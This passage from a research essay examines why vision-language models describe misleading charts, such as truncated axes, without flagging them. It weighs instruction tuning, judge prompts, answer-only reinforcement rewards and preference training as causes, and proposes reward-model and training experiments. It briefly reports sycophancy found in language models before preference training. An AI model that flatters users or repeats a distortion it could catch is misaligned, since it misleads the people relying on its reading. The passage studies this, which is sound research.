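Instruction tuning is one possible cause of restatement. If the examples pair charts with plain captions such as "The chart shows sales rising from 50 to 55", a model can learn to restate charts by imitation, even if no rater prefers restatement. This is plausible because Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy in their models was present before preference training. Evaluation can reinforce the habit. The judge in *Judging the Judges* (2025) is instructed to give a score from 1 to 5 by comparison with a reference answer. If the reference is a plain description,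 an accurate warning about the axis may not raise the score and may even lower it.

Reinforcement learning on chart questions encourages models to read charts correctly but gives them no reason to flag misleading ones. If a program rewards the answer "10%", a response that also explains the truncated axis gets the same reward, and a penalty for length would discourage the explanation. This kind of training has become common for charts, and *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) surveys methods that use it to improve reasoning and the choice of tools.

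Preference training doesn't have to rely on raters' tastes. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of similar charts. For each chart, the preferred answer is the correct one, and the rejected answer is the one that would be correct for the other chart. A developer could build such pairs from a clean and a misleading chart of the same data, and prefer answers that flag the misleader only where it exists. Any harm from preference training would therefore come from the choice of comparisons, which developers can change.

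### A test that would separate the causes

No published study appears to have tested the same VLM on misleading charts before and after preference training, or compared reward-model scores for otherwise similar answers with and without a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested a model before and after training on misleading charts, but they based rewards on known correct answers rather than preferences.

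The reward models are the easier part to test. For each misleading chart, researchers could write four answers that vary the conclusion and the warning separately:

| | With a warning | With a neutral detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct conclusion** | "Sales rose by 10%. The axis starts at 45, which exaggerates the rise." | "Sales rose by 10%. The chart has two bars, one for each year." |
| **Wrong conclusion** | "Sales rose by 100%. The axis starts at 45, which exaggerates the rise." | "Sales rose by 100%. The chart has two bars, one for each year." |

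All four answers have the same number of words, so length cannot explain a difference in scores. Comparing the rows shows how much a correct conclusion changes the score, and comparing the columns shows how much a warning does. The researchers would then score the same answers for a clean version of the chart, where the warning is false. If the reward model checks warnings against the image, a warning should raise the score only for the misleading chart. If it favours answers that sound thorough, a warning would raise the score for both charts, and if it penalises criticism, a warning would lower the score for both. VisDeception's 800 pairs of charts would suit this test because each has a known correct answer.

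Human raters could compare the same answers. About 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split. Telling half of the raters about the misleader beforehand would show whether any preference for restatement arises because raters miss it.

Training the model is the harder part. Researchers could make three copies of one instruction-tuned VLM. They would train the first on ordinary preference data and the second on the same data, but with experts' choices replacing the original ones wherever an answer questions an image or a claim. The third would get an equal amount of further instruction tuning, to control for the additional training. The original and the three copies would then answer "What does this chart show?" in their own words for clean and misleading charts. The researchers would count how often each version repeated the distortion,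 corrected it, flagged it or raised a false alarm. They would also ask each version to read off individual values and say where the axis starts, to check whether training had changed its perception.

If training on ordinary preferences discourages flagging, it should reduce flagging in the first copy but not in the other two, and all versions should read the axis equally well. If instruction data is responsible, the original should already flag very little. If perception is the problem, the versions that don't flag the axis should also be unable to identify where it starts. A further copy, trained with reinforcement learning on chart questions, would show whether rewarding only the final answer makes a model less likely to mention the axis.
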